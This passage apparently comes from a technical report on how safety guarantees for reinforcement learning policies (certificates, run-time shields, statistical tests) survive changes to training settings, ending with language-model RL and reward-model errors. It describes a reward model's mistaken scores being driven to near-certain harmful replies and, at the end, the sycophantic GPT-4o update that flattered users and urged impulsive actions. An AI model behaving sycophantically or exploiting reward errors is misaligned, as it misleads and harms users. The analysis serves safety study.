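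SafeAdapt next works out how far the parameters can move. It gives each parameter a range centred on its old value, and together the ranges form a box. To check a box, it passes the ranges through the network. For example, a weight between 1.9 and 2.1 and an input of 3 give a product between 5.7 and 6.3. This produces a range for each action's score, which the method uses to calculate the lowest value the safe total could take. It looks for the largest box in which that value stays above the threshold in every critical state. The ranges become looser with every layer, so a deep network tends to get a smaller box.

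Training then continues from the old policy, but after each update, clipping moves any parameter outside its range to the nearest end of that range. Suppose a parameter was 0.80 and its range is 0.75 to 0.85. If the update changes it to 0.79, clipping leaves it there. If the update changes it to 0.92, clipping sets it to 0.85. With a much higher learning rate, the update might change it to 1.60, and clipping would again set it to 0.85.

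The theorem states that every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every critical state, and that this holds after each update, not only at the end. It rests on four assumptions:

- There is a finite number of states and actions, so that the list of critical states can be complete.
- Every critical state has at least one safe action.
- The old policy already meets the threshold.
- In service, the system always takes the most probable action.

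The labels must also be correct, and the calculated ranges must contain every value that the scores can take.

The first assumption rules out many real controllers. The delivery vehicle receives 48 distance readings, and rounding each to ten levels would still give 10⁴⁸ states. The second assumption can fail for anything with momentum, because a vehicle that is already too close and moving too fast has no safe action left.

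### The Frozen Lake results

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a standard grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained a safe policy on one 4 × 4 layout and then continued training it on a layout with holes in different places. The network received a label for the current layout, so it could in principle learn both.

SafeAdapt was compared with plain fine-tuning and with EWC (elastic weight consolidation), which adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for the old task. All three used PPO. The table gives averages over 10 seeds.

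| Policy | Critical states with a safe choice, old layout | Safe trajectories, old layout | Reward, old layout | Reward, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

All three methods earned full reward on the new layout, so a developer could not have told them apart by reward alone. The share of safe states is also a poor guide to the share of safe trajectories. After plain fine-tuning, the policy chose safely in 88% of the critical states, but on nine out of ten seeds it still took an unsafe action while crossing the old lake.

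EWC's result shows that penalizing large changes does not guarantee that they won't happen. A strong enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty, whereas clipping does not depend on the size of the reward.

In a second game, Poisoned Apple, every trajectory on the old task stayed safe after plain fine-tuning and after EWC, although the resulting policies chose a safe action in only 93% of the critical states. The unsafe choices were in states that the policies did not visit, but a later change could make a policy visit them.

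SafeAdapt's restriction somewhat reduced performance on larger lakes. On an 8 × 8 layout, its success rate on the new task was 0.88, compared with 1.00 for the other two methods. The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that performs well, and a larger environment has more critical states for one box to satisfy. The 0.88 rate matches seven successes in eight runs more closely than any whole number of successes in ten, so this result may come from fewer than the stated 10 seeds.

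### Changes that the SafeAdapt certificate survives

The theorem concerns only the final parameters, so the certificate remains valid if the learning rate, discount factor, batch size or reward changes. It also remains valid if another gradient-based algorithm replaces PPO, provided the new algorithm trains the same network and clips the parameters after every update. The experiments used only PPO, so we don't know how well other algorithms perform inside the box, but the safety argument does not depend on their performance.

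Training has to start from the certified policy. Random starting parameters would mostly lie outside the box, and clipping them would produce a policy on the box's edge that had learned nothing useful. A developer who wants to train from scratch therefore cannot practically keep the certificate.

Four other changes end it:

- **A new network design.** The box contains one range for each old parameter, and the new network has different parameters.
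- **A new state encoding.** If the developer swaps two inputs or rescales a sensor, the same parameters produce different scores. The calculation covered the old inputs.
- **A new set of actions.** The labels say nothing about an added action, and its score could now be the highest.
- **Sampled actions instead of the top choice.** With three safe actions out of four, the certificate allows the unsafe one a probability of almost 0.25. A system that samples its actions and passes through ten such states could take an unsafe action on up to 94% of its runs.

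The method may sharpen the probabilities before it applies the threshold, because sharpening does not change which action is most likely. Actions sampled from the unsharpened policy could then be unsafe with a probability above 0.25.

SafeAdapt's certificate covers only the old task's hazards. In Frozen Lake, it guarantees that the agent still avoids the old holes when it returns to the old layout, but not that it avoids the new ones. A hyperparameter edit usually leaves the task and its hazards unchanged, so SafeAdapt is better suited to hyperparameter edits than to the task changes in its own experiments, at least for systems small enough to meet its assumptions.

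### Run-time shields

A run-time shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that look unsafe. The shield works the same way whether PPO or SAC trained the policy, so a developer can change the learner without redesigning the shield. The safety guarantee depends on the shield's model of the world and its fallback action.

Timing is the easiest of these assumptions to break. Suppose a vehicle drives at 2 metres per second, and at each decision a shield checks the distance to the nearest obstacle and brakes if it is less than 0.5 metres. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle travels 0.2 metres between checks. If an obstacle is 0.51 metres away at one check, the shield won't brake until the next, when the obstacle is 0.31 metres away.

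The developer then lengthens the interval to 0.4 seconds to save computing power, so the vehicle travels 0.8 metres between checks. An obstacle 0.51 metres away again passes the check, and the vehicle hits it about a quarter of a second later, before the next check. The shield's code and its 0.5-metre margin have not changed.

The margin has to cover the distance the vehicle travels between checks plus its braking distance. For a vehicle that moves at 2 metres per second and needs 0.25 metres to stop, lengthening the interval between checks from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds raises the minimum margin from 0.45 to 1.05 metres. A margin of 0.5 metres is enough only for intervals of up to 0.125 seconds.

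SafeAdapt's labels have the same weakness, because they describe what can happen by the next step. If the step is longer, an action that used to be safe may lead to a hazard, so the developer has to relabel the actions and calculate a new box.

A more sophisticated shield can fail because of a much smaller difference. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to stabilise simulated systems, including a pendulum and several kinds of quadrotor. Each policy chose an action and the time until its next decision. A shield used a simplified model to predict the next state. If the predicted tilt was too large, the shield handed control to a conventional backup controller and scheduled the next decision after the shortest allowed interval.

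The proof behind this shield uses a number that measures how far the system is from its resting position. It shows that, in the simplified model, the backup controller never increases that number as long as its command stays within the motor limits. The proof depends on the physics, the backup controller and the shortest interval, but not on the policy.

The condition holds for the pendulum, the cart-pole and the flat quadrotor, but fails for a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables. The shortest interval was 0.04 seconds, and the backup controller is stable only up to about 0.037 seconds. At 0.04 seconds, some deviations in the simplified model grow by 19% with each decision, so they are almost six times as large after ten.

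Haroon and colleagues deliberately kept this interval to see how a policy would behave without the certificate. Their SAC policy never triggered the shield in any of the tests, even when they changed the quadrotor's mass by 30%. This result covers only one policy in the tested conditions. If a retrained policy did trigger the shield, the backup controller would take over and could make things worse. The developer could restore the condition with a shorter interval or a backup controller designed for 0.04 seconds.

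Even where the proof holds, it does not directly show that the tilt stays below its limit, because the tilt can briefly rise while the measure falls. It is also a proof about the simplified model, which becomes less accurate far from the resting position.

A shield can remain valid under a new algorithm while the system becomes useless. In the pendulum task, the goal was to lengthen the interval between decisions. Policies trained with DQN, the simpler forerunner of DDQN, averaged 0.397 seconds. With PPO and the same shield, the best result was about 0.09 seconds, because the policies either settled on the shortest interval or repeatedly triggered the shield.

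A monitor that learned to predict failures from the old policy's behaviour depends on that policy, so it needs new validation after retraining, as the delivery vehicle's tuned monitor does.

### When a bound keeps its number but changes its meaning

Units can shift without anybody deciding to change them. Many robot policies produce actions on a scale from −1 to 1, and a separate formula converts these to physical movements. Developers often set the scale from the training data, so that −1 stands for the 1st percentile of recorded movements and 1 for the 99th. If q₁ and q₉₉ are those percentiles, an output y gives the movement

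q₁ + (y + 1)/2 × (q₉₉ − q₁).

Suppose the percentiles for one joint are −0.10 and 0.10 radians. An output of 0.5 then turns the joint by 0.05 radians. The developer adds data from a new task with larger movements and recalculates the percentiles as −0.20 and 0.20, so the same output now turns the joint by 0.10 radians. A shield that limits the output to 0.5 still enforces that limit, but it now allows movements twice as large.

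If the new percentiles are not symmetric around zero, an output of 0 will also move the joint instead of keeping it still. With a range from −0.10 to 0.30, it turns the joint by 0.10 radians.

In their survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that a guard holds only for the controller and normalisation on which its developers validated it. A bound set in the old coordinates must be checked again when the normalisation statistics change. They infer the danger to safety bounds from how the coordinates shift, and report no accident or safety test.

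*FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well real robot arms kept old skills while learning new ones. The arms learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, but reinforcement learning converts outputs to movements in the same way. The paper compared several ways of handling the statistics on four sequences of five tasks each, with scores out of 100.

Recalculating the statistics after every task gave an average final score of 59.0, and scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 22.7 points after the arms had learned them. Training on each task with its own statistics but running every task with the first task's statistics gave 25.9. Hong and colleagues' method calculates the statistics once, from eight recordings of general movements, and then freezes them. It scored 95.3, with almost no loss on earlier tasks.

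Freezing the statistics would also keep the meaning of a safety bound fixed, but the range has to suit later tasks. When Hong and colleagues made the frozen range 2.5 times as wide, the score fell by about 24 points on both sequences they tested. A developer who expects to add tasks should choose the range with them in mind before certification.

A shield that checks the movement in radians, after the policy's output has been converted, still enforces the same limit. The policy needs new tests, though, because the same outputs now produce different movements. Changing how inputs are normalised can also change the meaning of a verifier's property. If the property includes the bound that a distance reading is at most 0.05, for example, that number refers to a different distance once the scale changes.

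### Hard overrides and training penalties

A developer can use the same safety check as a hard override, which replaces flagged actions in service, or as a training penalty, which only makes the learner less likely to choose them. Haroon and colleagues compared the two, using the same prediction of the next state for both.

With DQN, the penalty version executed flagged actions on up to 35.4% of steps, even with the best policy saved during training. Its average time between decisions was 21% to 52% shorter than with the override. The policies at the end of training were worse, and on the pendulum they executed flagged actions on an average of 43% of steps, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across seeds.

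The override had no violations, partly because a violation is defined as carrying out an action that the check had flagged, which the override prevents. The result doesn't show that the check flags every dangerous action. The override version was also trained with a penalty, so the experiment measured the benefit of adding an override, not of leaving out the penalty.

The two versions performed almost equally on the three-dimensional quadrotor, where Haroon and colleagues used SAC. The penalty version had no violations and averaged about 0.31 seconds between decisions, compared with 0.30 for the override version. A penalty can work very well, but its success depends on the learning algorithm, so a developer who tested it with SAC and then switched to DQN would have no reason to expect the same result. The override blocks flagged actions under either algorithm.

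Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield can hide a policy's loss of safe behaviour instead of preventing it. This matters whenever the shield is imperfect. For example, if a shield misses one in 1,000 unsafe proposals and the old policy makes one such proposal every 10,000 decisions, one unsafe action gets through every 10 million decisions. If the new policy makes an unsafe proposal every 200 decisions, 50 unsafe actions get through in the same number of decisions, even though the shield is unchanged and the system may score as well as before.

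Developers should record how often the shield intervenes and compare the rate before and after the change. They should also test the policy in simulation with the shield switched off. A sharp rise in interventions is a reason to hold back the release even if no unsafe action has got through.

### How each guarantee fares under each change

The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. "Holds" means that the guarantee still covers what it covered before, and that any gaps it had remain.

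| Change | Proof about one network | Theorem about the training method | SafeAdapt certificate | Run-time shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate or discount factor | Prove again; old work may help if the parameters move little | Holds if the new value meets the conditions; recalculate any bound that depends on it | Holds if training starts from the certified policy and clips every update | Holds |
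| Learning algorithm | Prove again | Lapses unless the new algorithm has its own theorem | Holds on the same terms, for the same network | Holds, but check how often it intervenes |
| Network design | Prove again, without the old work | Check the conditions | Lapses | Holds |
| State encoding or input scale | Restate the property and prove again | Check the conditions | Lapses | Holds if the shield reads its own sensors in physical units |
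| Set of actions | Restate the property and prove again | Check the conditions | Lapses | Check that it recognises the new actions |
| Scale of the actions | Check what each output now does | Check that the costs and limits still mean the same | Relabel the actions and calculate a new box | Holds only if it checks physical movements |
| Sampled instead of top-scoring actions | Does not cover the sampled actions | Check which kind of policy the theorem assumes | Lapses | Holds |
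| Longer decision interval | Recalculate the distances and prove again | Check everything that counts steps | Relabel the actions and calculate a new box | Recalculate the margin and check the backup controller |

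## Testing the new policy: how many runs, seeds and candidates

Proofs and run-time shields rarely cover everything a new policy might do, so the developer must still measure how often it fails. This requires test runs, usually in simulation, each of which is one complete mission that either fails or succeeds. The number of runs needed depends on the failure rate the safety case allows, how many policies the developer tried before choosing this one, and whether the claim covers one policy or every policy the configuration may produce.

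### What a test without failures supports

If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean runs, the limit is still just under 3%. Hanley published the 3/n rule, or "rule of three", in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because no patient has yet been harmed.

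To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a developer needs 2,995 runs without a failure. The documentation of reliability, a Python package for engineers, gives the same number for testing components. The 95% means that a policy with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a policy that passed has a 95% chance of being safe.

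One failure in the 2,995 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.0 to about 1.6 per 1,000. To keep the original claim, the developer would have needed about 4,740 runs with only that failure, or about 6,300 with two. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same trade-off for a looser claim, a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence.

| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
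|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

A policy far below the limit needs few runs to pass, while one just below it needs thousands. Training for a wide margin may therefore take less work than proving a narrow one.

GS and colleagues suggest starting small and adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves time, but the confidence level no longer holds if the developer checks the table after each batch. A policy that fails on exactly 5% of missions has a 10% chance of passing at 45 runs, but about an 18% chance of passing at some point if the developer also accepts one failure in 77 runs or two in 105. Some tests allow for repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares a new robot policy with a baseline and sets a valid stopping rule in advance,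 and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to scores that are more informative than pass or fail.

The developer also has to define failure before testing, because choosing the definition after seeing the results could decide whether the policy passes. GS and colleagues count a run as failed if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, so that a policy can't pass by stopping early. For one policy on a simulated navigation task, the upper limit on the failure rate averaged 3.3% across nine noise settings with a budget of 100 points, and 47.5% with a budget of 25.

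### How a hyperparameter search spoils the test

A developer who changes a hyperparameter usually trains more than one policy. Suppose a search produces 20 candidates, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 missions, so none is below the limit. Each has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reviewer who saw only the winner's test record would see no failures and would not know about the other 19 candidates.

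When all the candidates face the same scenarios, their results tend to agree, so the chance of a false pass is usually below 64%, though it can still be far above 5%.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each candidate by dividing the 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each has a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly and needs about 5,990 clean runs instead of 2,995. The correction works even if the candidates' results are dependent. The number of runs needed per candidate grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the developer also chooses among five saved versions of each policy, there are 100 candidates, and each needs about 7,600 clean runs.

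The correction can change whether a policy passes. GS and colleagues applied it across their nine noise settings, with a failure limit of 5%. One policy, trained with a constraint multiplier and TRPO (the forerunner of PPO), failed on 4.60% of 10,000 runs of a simulated car task. The corrected upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, so they rejected the policy. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

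*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) uses a weaker correction, which limits the expected share of unsafe policies among those that pass. This makes sense for a method that deploys several policies. A developer who will release only one needs the stricter correction, because the candidate with the highest reward may have gained it by taking risks.

The other remedy is to choose a candidate using one set of tests and certify it using another. The developer could give each of the 20 candidates 500 runs, then test only the winner on 2,995 fresh scenarios. This takes 12,995 runs, compared with up to 119,800 for the stricter threshold. The first set doesn't weaken the safety claim, however small or biased it is, though a poor choice wastes the second test. In *What Broke & Why*, a book on training language models, Verma (2026) reports that a ranking based on 36 test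 samples changed when he expanded the test to 500.

The second set of scenarios works only once. If the winner fails and the developer tests the runner-up on the same scenarios, the developer is again using test results to choose among candidates.

### The Seldonian safety test

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built this separation into the learning algorithm itself. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of error, δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

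1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose one candidate policy.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper limit on g for that candidate, at a confidence of 1 − δ.
4. It returns the candidate if the limit is zero or less. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The chance that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy is at most δ. The argument requires the candidate to be fixed before the second part of the data is used, but it doesn't depend on how the candidate was produced from the first part. A developer could therefore replace PPO with SAC or lower the discount factor and keep the same guarantee. The definition of a safe algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) requires the guarantee to hold however the hyperparameters are tuned.

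The probability that a policy that passed is safe still depends on the learner. Suppose there are 100 separate projects, each with its own data and a δ of 5%. If 90 of the candidates are unsafe, about 4.5 of them will pass. If eight of the ten safe ones also pass, 36% of the released policies are unsafe, even though the guarantee held in every project. If a better learner produced only ten unsafe candidates, the share would be below 1% at the same pass rates.

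Thomas and colleagues tested the design on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, where the policy decided how much insulin to inject before a meal. The data were daily records from an initial policy, and the safety requirement was that a new policy should not make low blood sugar more common than the initial one did. A conventional algorithm often returned policies that broke this requirement, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned one that did in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. By the rule of three, 200 trials without a violation support an error rate below 1.5%.

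The guarantee depends on assumptions that a change of algorithm does not affect but other events can break. The test data must represent the conditions in service, so the guarantee does not cover a patient whose metabolism has changed. The measure g must also capture the harm, and Thomas and colleagues exclude from the guarantee behaviour that the user never thought of.

The statistical method also has to suit the data. Some versions, which Thomas and colleagues call quasi-Seldonian, use Student's t-test. This test relies on an approximation that breaks down when failures are rare. After 100 clean runs, the measured variation is zero, so the t-test would put the upper limit on the failure rate at exactly 0%. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation but can need far more data, such as about 1.5 million clean runs to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. For pass-or-fail results,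 the exact formula behind the 2,995 runs avoids both problems.

Reusing the test data invalidates the guarantee. After "no solution found", a developer will be tempted to adjust a hyperparameter and try again on the same data. The next candidate then depends on the earlier result, and with enough attempts one will pass by luck. Adding the failed scenarios to the training data makes this worse, because the next policy can learn them without becoming safer elsewhere. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data to be separate from learning data, partly for this reason.

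Even with fresh data, each attempt adds another chance of error. To keep the total within 5%, the developer can divide the 5% among the attempts in advance, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each later attempt. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the first attempt then needs 3,688 clean runs, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) raises the separate limitation that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that another algorithm has already trained. A developer can still apply the safety test to such a policy, but only to accept or reject it.

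### Testing a configuration that will retrain itself

If the system will retrain itself and release the result without a full test, the developer needs evidence about the configuration as well as any one policy. Each training run then counts as one trial, and the same formula applies with seeds in place of missions.

| Seeds tested, all safe | Upper limit on the share of unsafe training runs, at 95% confidence |
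|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If ten seeds all produce safe policies, the same configuration could still produce an unsafe policy in one training run out of four. GS and colleagues trained each algorithm with a single seed, so their certificates cover those networks but provide little evidence about what the same settings would produce in another run.

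Each seed also needs its own test, because a total pooled across seeds can be badly misleading. Testing ten policies with 2,995 clean runs each takes 29,950 runs, so a developer might prefer to give each policy 300 runs and report 3,000 clean runs in total. Suppose a configuration produces one policy in ten that fails on 1% of its missions, and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If a newly trained policy were used for each of 3,000 independent runs, all the runs would be clean only 5% of the time. With ten policies and 300 runs each, the chance is 37%, mostly because the ten may not include a bad one.

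Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that changing only the seed could produce learning curves that did not overlap, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Recent studies of safe reinforcement learning still find large differences. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the returns of paired reruns differed by as much as 47%, and in four of five pairs the safety cost differed more than twofold at some point in training. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model three times with the same reward, and one measured effect on its behaviour changed sign between seeds.

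A few seeds can also agree by chance. *CRAX* (2026) trained policies with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On two of them, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results. On most tasks, using more than five seeds made the estimate of the average score only slightly more precise. Five seeds may therefore be enough to compare average scores, but even if all five produce safe policies, up to 45% of training runs could still be unsafe.

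Other studies report little variation between seeds, although their numbers are less reassuring for a safety claim. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) calls the seed variance small on its goal-reaching tasks, with averages of around 0.003 to 0.004. For a success rate between 0 and 1, that is a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the score of a 32-billion-parameter language model trained to write code varied by at most half a point between seeds, but the rate at which its programs failed by running out of time or memory varied by 1.3 to 3.3 points.

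For two of the algorithms in *Beyond Success Rates*, the more successful configurations often varied more across seeds. A search that keeps the best-scoring configuration may therefore pick one whose next training run is worse.

Some of the variation between seeds is noise in the tests. A policy that succeeds on 80% of its missions can score anywhere from about 60% to 100% in a test of 20 runs. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which trained a robot arm by imitation, separated this noise from real differences between seeds by testing the same policies repeatedly. For one method, the seeds differed no more than repeated tests of the same policy would. For another, they differed in whether the arm started moving at all. More test runs reduce the noise in each policy's score, but estimating how much seeds differ requires more training runs.

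Comparing two configurations takes more seeds than most developers can afford. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a difference of 5 points with 80% probability, in a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, takes about 16 seeds per configuration. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 98. Training a large model that many times is far too expensive, and testing every new policy before release is usually a better use of the money.

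### Showing that the new policy is no worse than the old

Sometimes the developer wants to claim that the new policy is no worse than one with a good record in service. The common mistake is to compare the average failure rates and report no significant difference, because a small test can easily miss a real one. If each policy fails once in 20 runs, both have an observed failure rate of 5%, but the new policy's true rate could be as high as 22%.

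A proper test starts by assuming that the new policy is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin, and requires the data to rule this out. The developer fixes the margin before the test and runs both policies on the same scenarios. A scenario is a gain if only the new policy succeeds and a loss if only the old one does. The difference in success rate is the share of all scenarios that are gains minus the share that are losses, so scenarios where both policies succeed or both fail don't affect it.

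*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) is a good worked example, although its simulated warehouse robots follow hand-written rules instead of learned policies. The researchers wanted to reduce messages between robots without lowering the success rate by more than 5 percentage points compared with full communication. They searched many settings, then chose 25 and tested each on 3,000 fresh scenarios. For each setting, they subtracted an upper limit on the losses from a lower limit on the gains, correcting for all 25 comparisons.

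In the condition with eight robots, full communication succeeded on 99.1% of the fresh scenarios. The setting the search proposed succeeded on 94.7%, only 4.4 points lower, but it failed the test because the lower limit on the difference was −6.2 points, so the data did not rule out an unacceptable loss. A setting with slightly more messages succeeded on 96.3% and passed, with a lower limit of −4.4 points. The researchers note that a failed test does not prove a setting inadequate, and that every further round needs new scenarios and its own share of the permitted error.

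A margin of 5 percentage points is far too wide for rare accidents. If the old policy fails once in 1,000 missions, that margin would allow the new one to fail 51 times in 1,000. To support a tighter claim, the developer can run both policies on the same scenarios and count only the losses, which are the scenarios where the new policy fails and the old one succeeds. The failure rate cannot rise by more than the share of scenarios that are losses. If 2,995 paired scenarios produce no losses, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate has risen by less than 1 in 1,000.

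Two policies can also have the same average failure rate but put different people or things at risk. Suppose 10% of a delivery vehicle's missions take place at night, and the old policy fails on 5% of missions at any hour. The new one fails on 4% by day and 14% at night. Its average is also 5%, so even a very large test would show no difference in overall safety. The developer can catch this by setting a separate margin for each condition that matters, which requires another correction for multiple tests.

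Pairing requires a simulator that can repeat a scenario exactly. If the simulator draws random numbers in sequence, two policies that act differently will soon get different random numbers for the same event. The warehouse study avoided this by deriving each message's random number from the scenario and the message's details. In one simulator used for *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the supplied seeds did not reproduce the starting states, so strict pairing would have been impossible.

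A new policy can also pass a relative test while keeping the old policy's faults. If both policies fail on 20% of missions, the new one can pass easily, so the developer should also test it against the absolute limit.

### What more runs cannot fix

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If a developer replays 300 layouts ten times each with a deterministic policy and simulator, the 3,000 failure-free results contain only 300 different missions, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, not 0.1%. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a fresh random state before every run and draw new noise each time, so nothing carries over from one run to the next.

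The scenarios should also be new to the policy. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* states that one set of its tests drew 50 scenarios per policy from the same pool as the training scenarios. Even 50 runs without a failure would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 5.8% in situations like those the policy had trained on.

Running more simulations does not reduce the error caused by differences between the simulator and the real world. In a navigation task tested by GS and colleagues, the safest policy failed on 2.9% of missions with perfect sensors. Adding random noise scaled to 5% of each sensor reading's range raised the failure rate to 38.9%, while adding twice as much noise to the actions instead left it at about 3%. Each figure is precise because it comes from 10,000 runs, but a developer who had tested only with perfect sensors would have certified the policy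 for conditions it might never meet. The remedy is to vary the doubtful parts of the simulator and check its predictions against a smaller number of real missions before any trial in service.

Tests can miss rare events even in a perfect simulator. A situation that arises once in 10,000 missions has a 74% chance of never appearing in 2,995 runs. If the network is too large to verify formally, the developer can start missions in that situation. If the policy completes 299 such runs without a failure, it fails there at most 1% of the time, so the situation adds at most one failure per million missions.

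That last step assumes that the new policy gets into the situation as rarely as the old one did, but a new learning algorithm may change how often this happens. If the old policy kept the vehicle in the middle of the aisle, the records contain few moments close to a shelf, so starting positions taken from them would hardly test a new policy that turns close to the shelves.

Methods that evaluate a new policy from the old one's records have the same weakness. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) estimates a new policy's safety this way before release, which avoids exposing people and equipment to a risky trial. A common technique weights each recorded outcome by how much more often the new policy would have taken the same actions. If the old policy chose an action half the time and the new one would choose it 90% of the time, the weight is 1.8. Over ten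 such decisions the weights multiply to about 357, so a few records can determine the estimate. If the old policy never took an action, there are no records of it to weight.

The developer should therefore draw test scenarios from a description of the task, run the new policy through complete missions, and record which situations it gets into. The targeted tests can start from those situations, as long as the final certification uses missions nobody has looked at before.

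## Changing the reinforcement learning of a language model in service

The developer of a language model often doesn't know which behaviour a new round of training will change, and so may have no test for it. By contrast, a test can count a delivery vehicle's collisions because everyone agrees on what a collision is. New rounds of training also come often. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The formal tests did not detect a problem with an April 2025 update.

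### How the reward changes the replies

A language model's policy is the network itself. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the prompt and the text so far, and a reply is a long sequence of tokens chosen this way. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate a broad set of good replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely.

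One common signal is the score from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which replies people prefer. It makes mistakes, and training makes a reply more likely even if its high score is a mistake. The KL penalty limits the damage by charging the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

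where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this objective is

p(reply) = p_ref(reply) × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z,

where p_ref is the reference model's probability and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from rewriting the objective as β × log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ p). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, so the objective is highest when it is zero, which happens only when the policy equals p.

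Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores that reply 1 point higher than every other reply. The table gives the harmful reply's probability under the best policy.

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore makes an occasional fault nearly certain. Average reward would rise on the developer's graph, because the model now nearly always gives the highest-scoring reply. As with the discount factor and the shortcut, the new policy is the correct solution to the new objective.

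In this example, the harmful reply becomes more likely than all other replies combined once the reward model overrates it by more than β × ln 99, which is about 4.6β, or 0.46 points when β is 0.1. A rarer reply is only a little safer: if the reference model gives it once in a million times, the threshold is 13.8β, or 1.4 points when β is 0.1. Testers of the reference model would be unlikely to see that reply even once.

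Two other edits have the same effect as lowering β. One is scaling up the reward model's output, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. The other is starting each update from the last release and using that release as the new reference model, which lets drift accumulate. With β held at 0.5, the harmful reply reaches 7% after one update, 36% after two and 80% after three.

### When training stops before the optimum

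The formula describes training that has converged. Most runs stop earlier, so the learning rate and the number of updates also affect how often the model gives the harmful reply. In an idealised version of the algorithm, each update closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the reply's current and final log-odds. This fraction is the learning rate multiplied by β.

With β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, each update closes 0.1% of the gap. The probability of the harmful reply is 2.5% after 100 updates and 34% after 500. If the developer doubles the learning rate, the probability after 500 updates is 85%. A developer who tried the new settings in a short run of 100 updates would have seen almost nothing wrong. Real networks respond less smoothly, because an update aimed at one prompt also changes the replies to other prompts.

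Most experiments that vary one optimisation setting at a time and measure a language model's safety use supervised fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own replies. A higher learning rate changes those replies, and therefore the data for the next update. A developer who changes the reinforcement learning usually has to rely on tests of the resulting model.

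### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including emotional over-reliance and risks to mental health.

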